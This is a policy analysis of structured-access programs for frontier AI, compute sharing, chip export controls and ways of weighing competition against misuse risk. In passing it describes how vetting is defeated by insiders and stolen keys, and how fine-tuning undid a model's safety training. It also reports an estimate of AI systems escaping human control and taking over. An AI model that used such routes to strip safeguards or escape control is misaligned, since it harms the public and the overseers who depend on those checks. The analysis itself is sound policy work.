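The best-known program began on April 7, 2026, when Anthropic decided not to offer Claude Mythos Preview to the general public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists 11 outside launch partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and JPMorganChase. More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software also got access. They could use the model to find and fix flaws in their own software and in open-source software. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits, after which participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens.

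In June Anthropic added about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that the company chose organizations for which a successful attack on their software could cause a catastrophe. For most partners, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also received access. In October Anthropic moved the existing members into its Specialized Access tier.

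The defenders found flaws very quickly. In a May 22 progress report, Anthropic said it and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious ones. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in a single version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model.

Repairs to open-source software went much more slowly, because volunteers maintain much of it. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 projects, and the model flagged 6,202 flaws as serious. Reviewers checked 1,752 of these and confirmed 91% as real and 62% as serious. By the date of the report, Anthropic had told maintainers about roughly 530 serious flaws, and they had patched 75. Some maintainers asked the company to slow down.

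The backlog remained months later. VulnCheck, a security company, calculated that after five months of the project, maintainers had fixed 202 of the findings, or 0.8%, and only 9.8% had reached a maintainer. Those percentages imply a total of about 26,000 findings, close to the 23,019 possible flaws of all severities Anthropic had counted in open-source code by May. The total therefore probably leaves out most of what companies found and fixed in their own products. It also includes many minor or unconfirmed flaws, so 0.8% understates what the project achieved.

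The security technologist Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws and criticized Anthropic for withholding details. Anthropic has a good reason to withhold them, since publishing an unpatched flaw helps attackers, but this makes the results hard to check. The UK AI Security Institute provided some outside evidence of the model's strength when it reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated cyberattacks. That doesn't settle whether a cheaper, publicly available model could have found most of the same flaws.

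A head start helps defenders only if they use it to fix flaws. In June Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. If the program had admitted more organizations, they would have found more flaws in that time, but giving maintainers money and staff would probably have led to more fixes. In August Anthropic launched a $35 million fund for open-source security, according to its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*.

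### Other programs in cyber and biology

OpenAI started its own program, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026, and by April was expanding it to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) argues that it is not "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". The company prefers objective criteria and automated identity checks, which can admit a small organization as easily as a famous one. But it limited its most permissive model to vetted security companies, organizations and researchers.

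In August OpenAI divided access into Daybreak Blue, which offers general-purpose models for defensive work, and Daybreak Red, which offers models trained specifically for cybersecurity. On November 5 it released GPT-6 Cyber to a select group of Red customers. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) reports that the model wrote working exploits for 948 known Linux flaws, compared with 166 for an earlier OpenAI model. The model also found 81 serious, previously unknown flaws in Firefox. OpenAI rated the model's cyber capabilities "Critical", a level above its rating for GPT-5.6-Cyber, so some of the most dangerous models now reach customers through vetted access.

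Google took a similar approach in April 2025, when it offered Sec-Gemini v1, an experimental security model, to selected organizations and professionals for research.

Biology programs are newer and more cautious. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives approved professionals a version of Mythos with safeguards that permit research and development. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* reports that Anthropic had enrolled the first participants in partnership with the US government. When selecting institutions for its own program, OpenAI considers their biosafety, security and intended use of the model. Neither company appears to have published the number of participants or any results comparable to Glasswing's, so the evidence that structured access works comes almost entirely from cybersecurity.

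### What vetting cannot prevent

The misuse risk from each vetted user is low. The developer knows who the user is, can compare requests with the stated purpose, and can cut off access. A security company that attacked strangers could lose its business, and its employees could go to prison. The remaining risk comes mainly from insiders, stolen accounts and poor vetting.

An employee of an approved company can pass every check and later decide to help a criminal. Anthropic requires background checks and devices controlled by the user's organization for its higher tiers. Monitoring may catch an insider, but an illegal attack can look much like an authorized test. Monitoring also has gaps, because Anthropic lets organizations that are exempt from data retention use the program for internal work.

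Stolen accounts are easier to guard against. In one case described earlier, criminals used a stolen API key for about three weeks. Anthropic now requires Defense Access users to replace their keys at least every seven days, which would have limited those criminals to a week unless they also stole the new key. Since September, OpenAI has required individual Daybreak users to have hardware security keys, according to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.6-Cyber for Advanced Defensive Security Testing*.

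An identity check can confirm who an applicant is, but it is weak evidence of what they intend. Anthropic asks applicants for evidence that it can verify in public registries, but lets organizations attest to their own security controls. A hostile state could set up a real company with real employees and wait a year before applying.

Even when the risk per user is low, the total risk grows with the number of users. Suppose one approved user in 10,000 misuses the model or loses control of an account each year. A program with 5,000 users would average one such case every two years, while a program with 500,000 would average 50 a year. Anthropic wrote in June that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. If programs grow that large, they will begin to resemble ordinary API access with better identity checks.

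Well-behaved users create risks too. A thief who stole a defender's list of confirmed but unpatched flaws wouldn't need the model to exploit them. And vetting would not have prevented the July incident with Mythos 5, since the user was the UK AI Security Institute.

### Why the programs do little for rival developers

Structured access affects competition between security companies more than competition between AI developers. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organizations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. A security company with access can find flaws that an excluded competitor misses, so it may win that competitor's customers.

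Even an approved company needs Anthropic's permission for each service or product in which it uses the model for clients. Its staff may use Claude and give clients the finished work, or it may sell a defensive product that doesn't let clients direct the model. Anthropic does not yet accept applications for products that let clients prompt the model themselves. Anthropic also sells its own scanning product, Claude Security, which runs on Mythos. The limits have a safety reason, because Anthropic can't vet its customers' customers, but they also let Anthropic decide which competing products reach the market.

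OpenAI likewise lets approved partners build its cyber models into their products. This gives customers a wider choice of security products, but all of those products depend on OpenAI.

Google, Microsoft and Nvidia joined Glasswing although they develop their own AI models. They received Mythos Preview to secure their software but could not use it to sell a substitute for Claude. Anthropic could also end their access. The present programs therefore add very little contestability by the tests set out at the start.

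### What would make structured access more useful to rivals

A law could change who chooses the users. RUSI asks who sets the tiers, on what published criteria, and what recourse people have if they are denied access. A rejected applicant to Anthropic's program can reapply after seven days, but the same company decides again. A public body could publish its criteria, give reasons and hear appeals, and it would have no product to protect. Anthropic suggested in April that an independent body might eventually be the best home for large cybersecurity projects like Glasswing.

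The public body would need the power to order the incumbent to admit users and keep serving them, since the incumbent would still control the servers. The body would also need experts who could judge applications quickly. Political pressure could distort its decisions, as commercial interest can distort a company's.

Making rival developers eligible would matter more for competition. An incumbent could lift its filters on AI research for a few named rivals and keep them for everyone else. That could stop the incumbent's advantage from growing, but only if the rivals got access to its best internal model as soon as it began using that model itself, and got enough computing time. The law would also need a test for which rivals qualify.

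Monitoring creates a problem because a log of the rival's requests would reveal its research plans to the leader. Anthropic is introducing a system called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards that may partly solve this. It stores the data in cloud infrastructure that the customer controls, and by default the customer does any human review. A regulator could adapt this by appointing an outside reviewer, so that neither company had to trust the other. The reviewer would also have to look for distillation, since an approved rival that used the model heavily would be in a good position to copy its abilities.

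Finally, a law could require deeper access, letting rivals fine-tune the model on the incumbent's servers. Rivals could then adapt it to their own data and sell something distinctive without holding the weights, though they would lose the product if the incumbent closed their account. Fine-tuning also weakens safeguards. In 2023, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to undo the safety training of GPT-3.5 Turbo with only ten harmful examples. The incumbent would therefore have to inspect the training data and test each altered model before anyone used it.

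Internal inspection means examining the calculations inside a model as it works. This would help independent evaluators look for hidden faults. RUSI argues that evaluators will need more access as models become more sophisticated. Under the EU's code of practice, AI developers should give evaluators "appropriate access", but the code doesn't define the term. A rival could learn something about the incumbent's design by inspecting the model, but couldn't sell the model's services. Inspection therefore improves safety more than contestability, and the incumbent would have good reason to deny it to rivals.

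### Executive Order 14409

The US government began helping to choose users in 2026. On June 2, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a voluntary framework for the most capable models. According to Reddy's *#163 A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, national security agencies build a classified benchmark of cyber capabilities under the order. A developer may ask whether its unreleased model is capable enough to be covered, give the government up to 30 days of access before release, and work with the government to select "trusted partners" who also get the model early. The order states that none of this authorizes a mandatory licence.

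Ten days after that promise, the Commerce Department issued its export order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. On June 26, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request and told the government who they were. The administration approved a broad launch in early July, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. In early August, it reportedly completed the framework but did not publish it.

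The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the framework is voluntary in name only, because developers have seen what happened to Anthropic. It warns that an administration could secretly favor its allies, for example by making one political party a trusted partner before an election but not the other. That example is hypothetical, but secret criteria would make such favoritism hard to detect.

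Reddy adds that the framework creates pressure even without threats. A developer can't learn whether a classified benchmark covers its model without approaching the government, and early access gives the partners a commercial advantage. Reddy says developers could make the framework irrelevant by declining to take part, but thinks this is unlikely after the events of June.

Some facts support the view that the framework is voluntary. The order's text does not require developers to take part, and the Commerce Department acted against Anthropic under separate export rules. OpenAI agreed to a delay of less than two weeks, and the Center for American Progress itself accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. Still, a request carries more pressure when the government has just forced a competitor's models off the market. The best evidence that the framework is voluntary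 in practice would be a developer that refused a request and suffered no consequences, but there is no well-known example.

The EU has a more open legal basis for government access. RUSI points out that the EU AI Act gives the European Commission's AI Office published powers to request information and evaluate models. Those powers concern testing but do not determine which companies may use a model.

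The US government still has a role in the developers' own programs. Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access with the government, so rivals and foreign customers may need approval from both.

### Advantage between countries

When Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 in September, it gave access only to US organizations at first, and said it was coordinating with the government to extend access to other countries. Other countries benefit when American defenders fix a flaw in widely used software, because everyone can install the patch. They benefit much less when the flaw is in a national tax system or a hospital network that only local staff can examine, so those staff need their own access.

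RUSI argues that exclusion encourages other countries to build their own models or rely on open-weight ones. A group of British companies has announced plans for a "fully sovereign" frontier model, and Singapore's national AI program builds on Qwen, Alibaba's family of open-weight models. New national developers could eventually make the market more competitive, but building a frontier model takes years and a great deal of compute. Open-weight models are available immediately, and countries can use them without an American company's approval.

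## Sharing computing power

A government could also give rivals the compute to train their own models. It could build public computing centers, require cloud companies to sell capacity on equal terms, or make a leading developer give up part of the capacity it uses.

### Three ways to share compute

The United States already has a public program for sharing computing power, the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR). The National Science Foundation (NSF) says the program's pilot has supported more than 800 research projects since 2024, with help from over 25 private partners. NSF is now making the program permanent, and Bruch (2026) reports that NSF awarded $35 million over five years for a center to run it.

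CSET estimated that the initial pilot had about as much computing power as 5,000 H100s, the Nvidia chip that analysts use as a unit of compute. The largest known training run, for xAI's model Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, according to the research group Epoch AI. The table shows how long a run of that size would take on different amounts of capacity, if the chips averaged 40% of their top speed. The capacity figures for OpenAI come from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), and the figure for Colossus 1, a data center in Memphis, comes from Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

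| Capacity | H100 equivalents | Time for a run the size of Grok 4's |
|---|---|---|
| NAIRR pilot at its start | About 5,000 | At least 8 years |
| A tenth of OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025 | About 174,000 | 12 weeks |
| Colossus 1 | About 300,000 | 7 weeks |
| All of OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025 | About 1.74 million | 8 days |

Even the eight-year figure is too favorable to NAIRR, because its machines are spread across many sites and hundreds of projects share them. The program helps academics, but a public center that could support a rival to the leading developers would cost far more. Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. The July open letter on Microsoft's website called for wider compute access for startups and researchers but did not specify how much.

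A duty on cloud companies would reach much more capacity. It would forbid them to refuse or overcharge customers for competing with their own AI models. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the hardware they use from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle, so the duty would often fall on a leading developer's cloud supplier rather than on the developer.

Owners of computing power already rent it to direct competitors if the price is high enough. In 2026 SpaceX, which owns xAI, agreed to rent Anthropic all of its Colossus 1 data center and part of a second site for up to $15 billion a year. For a small rival, lack of money and the scarcity of chips are larger obstacles than owners refusing to rent to competitors. By May, the hourly price of renting an AI chip had risen about 30% that year, and Epoch AI thought OpenAI and Anthropic were the most likely causes. Requiring owners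 to rent on equal terms would not increase the supply of chips, so a regulator might also have to reserve some capacity for smaller developers.

Requiring the leading developer itself to share computing power would be the most drastic option, because the leader would lose whatever computing power the rival gained. In 2025, OpenAI used roughly half its compute for research and training and half to serve its users. Giving up a tenth of the total would slow one or the other. Slowing the leader could be the purpose. If a leader is pulling ahead by running AI researchers on its own chips, moving some of those chips to a rival would both slow the leader and speed up the rival, which no other remedy does. But the leader would have planned its products around that capacity, and where it rents the chips, a law would have to override its contracts with the cloud companies.

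### What a rival gains and what it still lacks

A rival that trains its own model owns the weights. It can sell the model as a substitute for the incumbent's, improve it and build a successor, and the incumbent can't switch the model off. The rival can still lose access to the chips, especially if they belong to the incumbent. But it can save copies of a partly trained model and continue training elsewhere if another provider has spare capacity.

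To produce a frontier model, a developer needs not only chips but also good training data, people who have built large models before, and methods that its competitors keep secret. Epoch AI estimates that Meta's main AI lab had about 1 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, not far below Anthropic's 1.2 million. Yet in May 2026 Epoch AI still described Meta as spending heavily to catch up.

Finding those methods takes a great deal of compute. Denain and Wu (2026) estimated in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that OpenAI spent about 10% of its 2024 research and development compute spending on the training runs behind its released models. The share was about 12% at the Chinese developer Z.ai and 23% at MiniMax. Most of the rest went to experiments, generating training data, and models that the companies never released.

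These shares give a rough idea of how long catching up would take. With a tenth of OpenAI's capacity, a rival could finish a run the size of Grok 4's in 12 weeks. If that run were 10% to 23% of the total work, the whole project would take between 1 and 2.5 years. This estimate uses spending as a measure of computing time. Matching the frontier would also require more compute by then, since Epoch AI finds that frontier training compute has grown about fivefold a year.

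xAI's experience supports a similar range for a new company. Even with exceptional funding, it took about two years from its founding in 2023 to release a model that competed with the best. Established developers need less time. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on Epoch AI's index of capability. The companies that make these open-weight models already have staff, data and working methods, so more chips would help them sooner than they would help a startup.

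### How shared compute could lead to harm

Sharing computing power doesn't immediately help an attacker, because the incumbent hands over no model. The danger comes later, if a recipient trains a model with dangerous abilities and protects it poorly. The same chips can train a model that translates contracts or one that writes exploits. Even a recipient that only wants a good programming model may end up with one that has cyber and AI research abilities, because these are hard to separate from ordinary programming.

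Each additional developer makes its own decisions about testing, filters and protection against theft, and a criminal needs only one of them to be careless. A company that has just received its first large allotment of chips may have a small safety team and investors who want a product quickly. It may also publish its model's weights, as many companies that are behind do to win users from better-known rivals.

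Some recipients would be more careful than the incumbent, and independent models reduce the chance that one hidden fault affects the whole industry. So the added risk depends more on who the new developers are and what they must do before release than on how many there are.

### Controls before harm occurs

Before renting chips to a customer, a cloud provider can check who owns the company and what it plans to train. This should be easier than vetting API users, because few customers want thousands of chips for months. But the provider earns money from the rental, so it has little reason to look closely. In March 2025 Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with hard drives full of training data and planned to bring the finished models home, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Fortune (2025). Their company had previously signed for the servers through a subsidiary registered in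 Singapore. Tom's Hardware reports that the Malaysian provider then asked the company to register in Malaysia to avoid scrutiny.

The US government has since taken over part of this check. A Commerce Department rule issued on November 16 requires a licence for any data center worldwide that serves companies headquartered in China and certain other countries above a set amount of computing power (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). The limit is equivalent to roughly 760 H100s.

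That limit is low, but efficient developers can train capable models with little computing power. DeepSeek reported that the final training of V3, the model on which it built R1, took about 2.8 million chip-hours. A data center just under the limit could repeat that run in about five months, and a customer could rent from several data centers at once.

Governments can also require reports of large training runs, which would warn them before a powerful model exists. The US executive order of October 2023 required developers to report runs above 10²⁶ operations, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The EU AI Act requires developers to notify the European Commission of runs above 10²⁵. DeepSeek's V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴, which is below both thresholds.

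Cloud providers could report what developers don't, but they usually can't see what a customer is training, only how many chips the customer uses and how heavily. The Cloud Security Act, a bill two members of Congress introduced in June 2026, would let providers voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026). A provider that did so could lose a large customer.

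The government could attach conditions to the compute. It might require each recipient to let outsiders test its model before release, to meet a security standard, and to get approval before publishing weights. The last condition matters most because nobody can reverse publication. But if the condition is only a term of the lease, a developer can copy the weights to another provider and ignore it. The condition would have to apply wherever the model runs, and a government can enforce that only against developers within its reach. Testers may also miss an ability that someone else later brings out.

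Finally, the provider can withdraw the capacity. This is a stronger threat than closing an API account, because a customer cut off halfway through a training run is left with an unfinished model. The threat no longer works once the customer has taken the finished weights elsewhere, as the engineers would have done on their hard drives.

Delay also weakens the November rule. Data centers that already serve Chinese customers have 90 days to get a licence, which is longer than DeepSeek took to complete the main stage of V3's training (less than two months). Chinese companies were rushing to secure Nvidia capacity abroad before the rule came out, according to International Business Times' *Chinese AI Firms Rush to Secure Nvidia Computing Power Overseas* (2026).

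As with API access, a regulator would also have to guard against cut-offs aimed at rivals.

### Rented capacity and chips sold outright

All these controls work better if the provider keeps the hardware and rents out access, because it then knows where the chips are and can cut off a customer. If it sells the chips, the buyer can move them, resell them or use them for years. The best evidence of what happens when hardware is no longer supervised comes from the American dispute over chip exports to China, although that dispute isn't about forced sharing.

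In July, Dario Amodei argued in Anthropic's statement that the United States should not sell powerful chips to China, because Chinese developers can't build stronger models than American ones without them. Nvidia's Jensen Huang told senators in a written statement on December 3 that he wants the world's AI infrastructure to be based on American technology, with the United States getting the most advanced chips first (Huang, *Statement of Jensen Huang*, 2026). The government had moved towards Nvidia's position in January, when BIS, the Commerce Department bureau in charge of export controls, began reviewing licence applications for certain chips to China case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them (*Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, 2026).

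Huang had long denied that smugglers were getting Nvidia's most advanced chips into China. At the Senate hearing, he publicly acknowledged for the first time that they were, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). He said Nvidia follows the export rules but can't control how its chips move through the supply chain. His written statement adds that no company can stop smuggling alone.

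Much of the hearing concerned Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company that US officials are investigating for diverting chips to China. Huang testified that Nvidia learned Megaspeed did not want it to look into some of the chips at Megaspeed's data centers. According to Bloomberg figures cited in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, while Nvidia counted about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Nvidia stopped selling to the company in June 2025, but Megaspeed already owned the chips. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

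Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's AI compute and as much as xAI had at the time. The true figure could be from 290,000 to 1.6 million, because the estimate rests on indictments, news investigations and a guess at how much smuggling went undetected. Trade records also suggest smuggling. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

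Nvidia has developed tracking technology called Fleet Intelligence to help detect chip smuggling. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, recommends checking who is using chips after a sale. Both measures are meant to recover some of the knowledge that a company renting out chips has from the start.

Renting doesn't guarantee supervision, though. In *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026), Tim Scott, the committee's Republican chair, cited reports that Chinese developers were using American chips remotely in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. Such rentals were generally legal until the November rule. A government that orders compute sharing would therefore do better to require rental rather than sale, and to keep the capacity in data centers its own inspectors can enter.

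### Whether compute sharing is the safest remedy

Sharing computing power looks safer than releasing a model because a rival still needs months or years to build something dangerous, and must do it in a large facility that a regulator can find. Defenders can use that time to prepare. In cybersecurity, they already do this with the lag between closed and open models, which Epoch AI put at 6 to 7 months in October, but forced release of model weights would remove that lag at once.

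This advantage shrinks as developers learn to do more with each chip. Anthropic says distillation takes much less compute than training from scratch, and a rival can often buy the answers it needs through an ordinary API. Published methods also save compute, since a follower can skip many of the experiments the leader ran. Denain and Wu say a competitor who learns what works could match a frontier model for a fraction of the original cost, though their data from three companies are too limited to show how large a fraction.

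The 5,000 H100 equivalents of the first NAIRR pilot could have repeated the final training run of DeepSeek's V3 in less than a month if they had been gathered in one place. V3 was close to the frontier when it came out in December 2024, but a regulator who looked only at the size of the largest training runs would have thought 5,000 chips far too few to matter. The comparison leaves out the computing power DeepSeek used for earlier experiments, and V3 is weak by the standards of 2026.

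A fixed limit on shared compute would become less protective every year as training methods improve. Suppose a regulator gives each rival a quarter of the compute needed to train a model with a certain dangerous ability, and better methods halve that requirement annually. After two years, each rival would have enough compute to train such a model. The regulator would therefore have to test the models that recipients build as well as count their chips.

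In the long run, the safety of compute sharing depends mostly on what recipients may do with their models. If they keep the weights private and maintain good safeguards, the world has a few more closed developers. If one of them publishes the weights of a model that matches the incumbent's, the result is much the same as a forced release of the incumbent's model, but it happens later.

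## Comparing contestability gained with misuse risk added

Weight release, API access, structured access and compute sharing each add some competition and some danger. The simplest way for a regulator to compare them is to divide the competition each one adds by the danger it adds.

### A simple ratio

We can measure the contestability a remedy adds by counting the extra rivals that could, within a year, offer a substitute the leader cannot switch off. This count includes companies that use the leader's API to help build their own models, but not those that only sell applications built on the API, because the leader can close their accounts.

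The added risk has two parts:

risk added = (malicious users reached × added chance that each succeeds × harm per success) + theft

The added chance is the uplift beyond what those users could already do. The theft term covers harm by people who were never meant to have access, such as someone who steals the weights from a licensee.

The numbers in this example are invented, and the unit of harm is arbitrary. Suppose public weights reach 2,000 malicious users and raise each one's chance of success by 1 in 1,000, and each success causes 20 units of harm. The expected added harm is 40 units, and theft adds none because the weights are already public. With an API, filters and account checks might cut the malicious users to 300 and the added chance to 1 in 4,000. The expected added harm is then 1.5 units, and theft of the weights might add another 0.5.

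| Remedy | Rivals gained | Risk added | Rivals per unit of risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public weights | 8 | 40 | 0.2 |
| API access | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Structured access | 0.5 | 0.4 | 1.25 |
| Compute sharing | 2 | 3 | 0.67 |

Half a rival means an even chance of gaining one. Structured access has by far the best ratio of rivals gained to risk added because it adds so little risk, but it opens the market least. A remedy that added a hundredth of a rival and a thousandth of a unit of risk would score 10, higher than anything in the table, but would leave the leader's position almost unchanged.

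Requiring a minimum number of rivals fixes this. If the regulator wants at least two, only public weights and compute sharing qualify, and compute sharing scores higher, at 0.67 to 0.2. But with a strict minimum, a small forecasting error can greatly increase the risk. If compute sharing were expected to produce 1.9 rivals instead of 2, it would no longer qualify, leaving the regulator with public weights at 13 times the risk.

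The regulator can also compare the options step by step, as health economists do with treatments, by dividing the rivals each step adds by the risk it adds. Moving from structured access to compute sharing adds 1.5 rivals and 2.6 units of risk, or 0.58 rivals per unit. Moving from compute sharing to public weights adds six more rivals and another 37 units of risk, or 0.16 rivals per unit. The regulator can then consider whether those last six rivals justify the added risk.

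*Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (2023) described a "Misuse-Use Tradeoff" and suggested comparing how much a restriction reduces misuse with how much it reduces legitimate use. That comparison treats all legitimate use alike, so it would not distinguish a new customer of the leading developer from a new competitor.

### Two changes to the example

If an equally capable open-weight model already exists, most of the eight rivals can build on it and most of the attackers can use it. Publishing the leader's weights might add only 0.4 rivals and 2 units of risk. The ratio is still 0.2, but the decision matters far less.

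OpenAI's release of gpt-oss was close to this case. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that the larger gpt-oss model scored only 1.2 percentage points below a leading closed OpenAI model on questions about practical laboratory problems relevant to biological risk. Open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot did about as well.

An existing model is a substitute only for people who can run it. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, notes that Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips for deploying Kimi K3. A small hospital or a lone criminal usually can't run that many. A smaller model with the same abilities could therefore add a lot of both competition and risk. Commey also considers a hostile state that already has an equivalent model. Withholding the leader's model doesn't weaken that state and may deprive defenders of a useful tool.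 The case for withholding then depends on less capable attackers and on irreversible losses.

Suppose instead that the risks in the table build up evenly over 24 months, and someone discovers serious harm in month 3. If the supplier can cut off the malicious users at once, the risk from the API stops at 0.25 units instead of 2, and the risk from structured access stops at 0.05 instead of 0.4. Their ratios rise to 4 and 10. The risk from public weights keeps building for the other 21 months and still reaches 40 units.

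Compute sharing falls somewhere in between, because the owner of the chips can stop an unfinished training run but not a finished model.

These improvements depend on the supplier removing only the malicious users. If it shuts the service down for everyone, as Anthropic did in June, the rivals lose access and the gain in contestability may disappear. The improvements also depend on someone noticing the harm. A supplier that monitors its own servers might find a problem in month 3, but nobody monitors every copy of a set of public weights, so a problem there might be found much later.

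### Why the ratio misleads for rare catastrophes

One remedy might cause ten deaths every year, while another might carry a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of killing a million people. Both cause ten expected deaths a year, so their risk counts equally in the ratio. But a government would see the deaths from the first remedy and could change course, whereas it would probably see nothing wrong with the second until a million people had died.

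The best published estimates of such risks are also very uncertain. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, modeled attacks by individuals or very small groups with a formula much like the risk formula above. It multiplies the number of people able to make a virus and avoid being stopped, the share who would try, the chance that an attack becomes an epidemic, and the number of deaths.

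Righetti then supposed that AI enabled another 10% of people with science degrees to make a virus as complex as influenza and helped them plan an attack. The number of people able to carry out the technical work rose from about 89,000 to 981,000. The yearly chance of an epidemic rose from 0.15% to about 1%, and expected deaths from 2,000 a year to 14,000. Those figures assume that nobody introduces further protections.

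The 90% range for the higher figure runs from 1,200 to 305,000 deaths a year. A ratio that divides by this figure would be about 250 times larger at the low end of the range than at the high end. A panel of six subject experts and five forecasters with strong track records gave a lower central estimate of 8,000, with a similarly wide range.

Waiting for evidence would not help a regulator narrow the range much. If the true risk were 1% a year, there would be a 90% chance of ten years without an epidemic. If it were 0.15%, the chance would be 98.5%, so a decade without an epidemic would be only very weak evidence for the lower figure.

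### Setting a risk limit first

A better rule is to set a limit on the added risk and then choose the remedy that produces the most rivals within it. In the invented example, the regulator would choose compute sharing with a limit of 5 units, API access with a limit of 2.5, and structured access with a limit of 1. It would choose public weights only if it were willing to accept 40 units.

Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, state a similar rule mathematically:

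B = max{X : R(C, A, D, K) ≤ R_max}

Here B is the widest access a regulator should allow, X is the breadth of access, and R is the expected risk. The risk depends on the model's capability (C), its autonomy (A), the seriousness of the field of use (D), and the strength of the remaining controls (K). Controls weaken as access widens, so the risk rises until it reaches the limit, R_max. Toh and Jain maximize access in general, but a competition regulator would need to maximize the number of independent rivals, because a million new API customers could all depend on one supplier.

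For rare catastrophes, the limit should apply to a pessimistic estimate of risk rather than the central one. In the example, compute sharing has a central estimate of 3 units, but if its risk could plausibly be as high as 9, it exceeds a limit of 5. The limit should also cover the total risk from successive releases.

Nuclear power offers a precedent. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses a benchmark of about one case of severe core damage per 10,000 years of reactor operation. Engineers can estimate how often such damage would occur by studying how pumps and valves fail. Nobody has comparable data on how often people with a new AI model would try to start an epidemic, so an AI limit would rest much more on judgment.

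Someone also has to choose the limit, and reasonable people will disagree about it. But that choice is at least visible, whereas using a ratio allows any amount of danger if there is enough added competition, without anyone openly deciding to allow it. Sometimes no remedy will satisfy both the limit and the minimum number of rivals. In the example, every option fails with a limit of 2.5 units and a minimum of two rivals, so the government would have to consider something other than forced sharing, such as price regulation.

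### Greenblatt's estimate for open-weight releases

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, made one of the few attempts to quantify the danger of open weights soon after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. In *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, he estimated that releasing open models that could significantly help amateurs make biological weapons would cause about 100,000 more deaths a year in expectation than if only well-protected closed models had such abilities.

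Most of this estimate comes from a small chance of a very deadly pandemic. Greenblatt put COVID-19's death toll at about 30 million and thought open models would raise the yearly chance of a comparable pandemic by somewhat more than 0.1%. An increase of exactly 0.1% would give 30,000 expected deaths, so the rest of the estimate must come from a higher probability, deadlier pandemics, or one attack inspiring others. He called the figure quite uncertain. One commenter on the LessWrong copy of the post thought 0.1% was too low.

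Greenblatt valued the lives lost at $100 billion to $1 trillion a year. To offset that, open release would have to raise economic output by roughly 0.1% to 1% more than closed release of the same model, and he doubted it would.

Even so, he thought the benefits of releasing such models probably outweighed the harms, for a reason unrelated to competition. He put the chance of AI systems escaping human control and taking over at roughly 30%. Open weights might reduce that danger because they let outside researchers study and retrain a model freely and make the public more aware of what AI can do. He therefore advised people worried about a takeover not to campaign against such releases, though he didn't endorse the releases himself.

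This argument depends heavily on the 30% figure, which many researchers would reject, and on outside safety research making a real difference. Greenblatt acknowledged that the benefits would be much smaller if companies gave safety researchers better access to closed models. Structured access could provide that access without giving the weights to everyone.

He also expected his conclusion to change once models could speed up progress in AI algorithms by a factor of about 1.5, or could copy themselves and survive without human help. METR's October estimate of Anthropic's acceleration suggests that the strongest models may be near or past the first threshold. So the argument probably no longer supports publishing a leader's best model, though it may still support publishing weaker ones.

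Commey takes a broader approach, comparing four policies by their total benefits and harms:

- keeping the model under the developer's control;
- giving selected defenders early access, then publishing the weights;
- publishing the weights at once with safeguards;
- publishing the weights at once with minimal restrictions.

Commey tried 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Immediate publication with safeguards did best in 44% of them, early access for defenders in 31%, control in 18%, and minimal restrictions in 7%. These are shares of the combinations tested, so they don't show how likely each policy is to be best. Widening the range of assumptions raised control's share to 32%, while narrowing it cut that share to 8%.

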